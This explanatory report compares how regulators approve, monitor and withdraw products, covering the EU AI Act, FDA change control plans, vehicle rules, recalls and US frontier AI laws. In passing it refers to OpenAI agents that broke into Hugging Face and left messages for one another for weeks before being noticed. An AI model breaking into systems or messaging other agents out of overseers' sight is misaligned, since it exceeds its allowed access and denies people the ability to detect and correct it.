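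Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 73, they must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and market surveillance authorities can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a system, even one that never had a certificate.

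None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system that is on the market before its date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The exemption spares developers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a better one is available.

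Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants, have had separate obligations since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can meet their safety obligations by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. The code requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. They must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete the update before users receive the change.

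A developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the risks have not changed or a more capable model is due within a month. This resembles the six-monthly review in OpenAI's framework. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

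These periods start when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement. A five-day deadline would not have shortened the seven weeks OpenAI took to raise the alarm about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an authority that wants early warnings also has to check how well developers look for incidents.

A developer can release a model without waiting for a response to its model report, because the report is not an application for approval. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also been able to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall cannot remove weights that people have already downloaded.

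### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without asking again.

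The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and the third assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a program finds bleeding in brain scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow the maker to add a third brand after retraining, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of the bleeds in a reserved set of scans. Extending the program to look for tumours as well would be outside the plan and require a new submission.

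If the reserved set contained only 100 scans with bleeding, a version that truly finds 87% of bleeds would still reach the 90% mark nearly one time in four. The FDA therefore has to examine the size and origin of the test set as well as the pass mark. It also has to trust the maker to apply the plan correctly, because no official reviews each update before it reaches patients.

A similar plan could work for the language model's misuse filter. An assessor might let the developer add newly discovered jailbreaks to the filter every day, if it still passes the old tests and wrong refusals stay below a limit. The plan would not cover a new kind of attack that required a different filter. Such plans speed up expected repairs and leave assessors more time for unexpected ones.

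The table compares the regimes so far. For Regulation No. 185, the reporting entry follows the draft of the parallel global template.

| Regime | What it approves | Duration | What requires a new assessment | Fastest report | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | Normally five years | A major change | No general deadline | National certification body |
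| EUCC | One version, with procedures for vulnerabilities | Normally up to five years | A major change; a relevant vulnerability leads to a review | Without undue delay | Certification body, national authority |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A vehicle type | Until withdrawal or the end of production | A change that the authority considers important enough | Prompt notification | Granting authority; other countries on their own territory |
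| EU driverless rules | A type of driving system | As above, or until new requirements overtake it | As above | Without delay | Approval authority, member states |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One system | Four or five years with a notified body, otherwise unlimited | A substantial modification | Two days | Notified body, market surveillance authority |
| FDA | A device and, if the maker wishes, its change plan | No fixed end | A significant change outside the plan | Five working days if urgent action is necessary | FDA |

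### How often authorities use their powers

Corrections are common. NHTSA counted more than 1,000 recalls in 2024, covering about 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, and manufacturers started most of them. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled medical devices the FDA had authorised by late 2024 were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is good evidence that the original reviews had not found all the important problems.

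Authorities withdraw approvals much less often. After the Volkswagen scandal, Germany ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015 but let owners keep driving them until their turn for repair came. When researchers found a flaw in another certified Infineon library in 2017, the Estonian government disabled the digital functions of about 760,000 identity cards until their holders renewed them. Withdrawing the chip's security certificate would not have protected anyone who already had a card.

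An authority can suspend a permit to operate a service more easily than the approval of a product, because it has to deal with one company instead of thousands of owners. California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, after a crash in which nobody was hurt, and withdrew the company's permit for testing with safety drivers in 2022. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, and Waymo lost its access to freeways in 2026.

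A low number of withdrawals can mean that products are safe, that recalls work, or that an authority is reluctant to act. The time from the first serious sign of a problem to a restriction is more informative. California took 22 days in the Cruise case. In the Volkswagen case, about 17 months passed between the publication of the road measurements and the German order. There are no cases to count yet for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

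The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. It requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, the most serious within five days, and calls these crashes a primary source of information on possible defects. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the agency has neither the legal power nor the staff to approve safety cases before release. Consumer Reports warns that without an independent assessment, manufacturers alone would decide whether their vehicles are safe enough. The large number of recalls shows that the American system corrects faults, but usually after the public has been exposed to them.

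### Frontier developers in the United States

The rules for American developers of the most capable AI models are weaker still, since there is no approval to withdraw. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models to the state.

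Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer count even if no one is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could easily fall outside the definition. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for companies the law classes as large. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

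In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger federal rules. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

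The waiting period is about as long as the 68 days between the first message that one of OpenAI's agents left for others and the company's alarm. A pause of that length would give staff a realistic chance of noticing a similar problem before the model had shaped its successor, but only if someone was searching the records in the meantime. This is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company.

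David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance department and a new competitor may not be able to. The waiting period could also protect the leading companies. If every company has to pause for 90 days at the same level of capability, the leader's rivals will later lose as much time as it did, so it will keep its lead.

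But some of the proposals would place substantial burdens on Anthropic. The government could block its training runs, and outside testers may find faults the company would rather have kept private. Regulatory capture is also possible without any new law, since developers currently set the thresholds for their own models and decide whether the models have reached them. Whether the plan would entrench the leading developers depends on details that Congress could settle. It could exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier, pay for the evaluators from public funds, and let rivals and independent researchers challenge decisions to approve or block a model.
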